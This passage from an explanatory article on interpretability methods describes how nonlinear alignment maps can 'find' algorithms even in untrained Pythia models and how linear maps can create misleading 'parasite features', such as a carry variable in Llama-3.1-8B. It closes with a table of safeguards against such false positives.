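Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times. Nonlinear maps fit both algorithms almost equally well, so their high accuracy could not show which one the network used.

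### Language models that can't do the task

Sutter and colleagues next tested Pythia language models of four sizes on sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one variable, which records whether the second name in the first sentence is the one repeated later. Changing this variable's value should switch the answer to the other name.

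Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But nonlinear maps reached perfect accuracy on untrained versions of all four models. They also worked on the two smaller models after training, though less accurately than before. Judged by these maps, the smaller models would seem to implement the algorithm better before training than after, even though they couldn't do the task at either point.

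These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network performs the task. A likely explanation is that the map performs the task itself. It can recover the names and their order from the activation, because even an untrained transformer preserves the information in its input. Sutter and colleagues prove that this preservation is almost certain for transformers with random real-valued weights. The map can then produce an activation that leads the model to output the right name.

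Moving from probes to interventions doesn't make an unrestricted claim of nonlinearity testable, because an alignment map with no limits can compute the effect of the swap, just as a probe with no limits can compute the label on its own.

### New names and simpler maps

Sutter and colleagues describe the lookup table in their proof as extreme overfitting, and say that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn a map that works on new inputs. However, testing on ordinary held-out data doesn't solve the problem, because the maps for untrained Pythia models were perfect on sentences that weren't in the training data.

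Those sentences contained names from the training data, however. When the test used only new names, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear one did reasonably well. The map for the untrained model had probably learned which activations produce particular names, while the trained model could already handle names in general. Testing on new names therefore makes the untrained model a useful control again.

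Testing a map on new inputs isn't always enough. The equality networks received new random vectors in every test, and the maps still reached over 80% on an untrained network. A rule that compares two vectors applies to any vectors, so a map can learn the rule and apply it to new ones. The best test inputs depend on what the map might have memorised.

Comparing maps of different complexity suggests that training makes the variable easier to isolate, much as a shorter description length would show that a property had become easier to decode. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the name task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map was almost perfect at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and the linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to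 see these results as support for a linear representation, but said that they couldn't justify this formally. The linear map was sometimes more accurate than the model, so it may have done some of the task itself.

Researchers can also limit the map's complexity in advance. A limit chosen after seeing the results has the same problem as a tolerance chosen after seeing a probe's accuracy. But even a limit chosen beforehand involves a trade-off, which Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps will miss a nonlinear code, while sufficiently flexible maps will find one whether or not it exists. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think a feature is linear, and otherwise see no principled way to choose.

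A specific nonlinear code makes this trade-off less severe. The onion formula, for instance, is nonlinear but can represent only a narrow range of codes, and it did poorly on small networks that stored their lists differently.

### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also make a network appear to use an algorithm it doesn't use. Its main example is the carry in two-digit addition. In 27 + 64, the units add up to more than 9, so a 1 carries to the tens, while in 18 + 11 nothing carries. If a model stores the carry as a variable, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81.

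A simplified version shows how a swap can succeed without any such variable. Suppose coordinate g is +1 when there is a carry and −1 when there isn't, but the later layers ignore it. Another coordinate, s, is normally 0. Raising it to 2 or more adds 10 to the answer, and lowering it to −2 or less subtracts 10. Now use the linear alignment map

$$\phi(g, s) = (g,\ s - 1.5g).$$

Copying the first new coordinate from the source and applying the inverse changes s in the base to

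$$s' = s_{\text{base}} + 1.5\,(g_{\text{source}} - g_{\text{base}}).$$

| Base | Source | New value of s | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | No carry | 0 | none |
| No carry | Carry | 3 | +10 |
| Carry | No carry | −3 | −10 |
| Carry | Carry | 0 | none |

The swap always has the effect that the carry algorithm predicts, even though the model never uses g. The map has combined two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that changes the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

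They found one in Llama-3.1-8B. Earlier researchers had failed to isolate the carry with rotations, but a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two coordinates worked much better. In Pythia-1B, the same kind of map made the gender of a sentence's subject seem to control whether the next verb was singular or plural. English has no such rule, and the model had no reason to learn one. They also proved that rotations alone can produce parasite features, though under stricter conditions.

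Sutter, Yao and colleagues suggest two ways to detect the problem. One is to move activations to points across the two-dimensional space the map found, then record the outputs. For the carry, one diagonal separated the two kinds of sum, and moving along the perpendicular diagonal changed the answer by 10. For ordinary subject-verb number agreement, the activations were already in the regions that produced the matching verbs.

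The other check is to remove the space altogether. This lowered Llama's accuracy on additions only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random two-dimensional spaces left it at 99.12% on average. By comparison, switching off the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified in the same model roughly halved its accuracy on calendar questions. The small drop on additions suggests that the model hardly relies on the space that seemed to contain the carry, though models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

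### What each safeguard rules out

| Safeguard | What it rules out | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples | Memorising the training examples | A decoder that has learned the task itself |
| Control task | The shortcut that the control imitates | Other shortcuts |
| Short description length | A decoder that needs most of the labels to learn the property | Information that is easy to read but that the network doesn't use |
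| Comparison with an untrained network | Success that depends only on the activations preserving the input | Information that training made accessible but that the network doesn't use |
| New names or other new content | A map tied to the content it was trained on | A map that has learned a general rule |
| Linear maps only | Lookup tables and other nonlinear calculations by the map | Parasite features |
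| Removing the space the map found | Directions that the network plainly relies on being mistaken for parasites | Parasites in a space that the network needs for something else |

Researchers can check a whole procedure by applying it to networks whose algorithms they already know, as Sutter and colleagues did with the two logical algorithms. To check a procedure for finding a proposed nonlinear code, they would train some networks to use that code and others to do the same task with a different code. If the decoder detects the proposed code in both groups, detecting it in a language model is not evidence that the model uses it.
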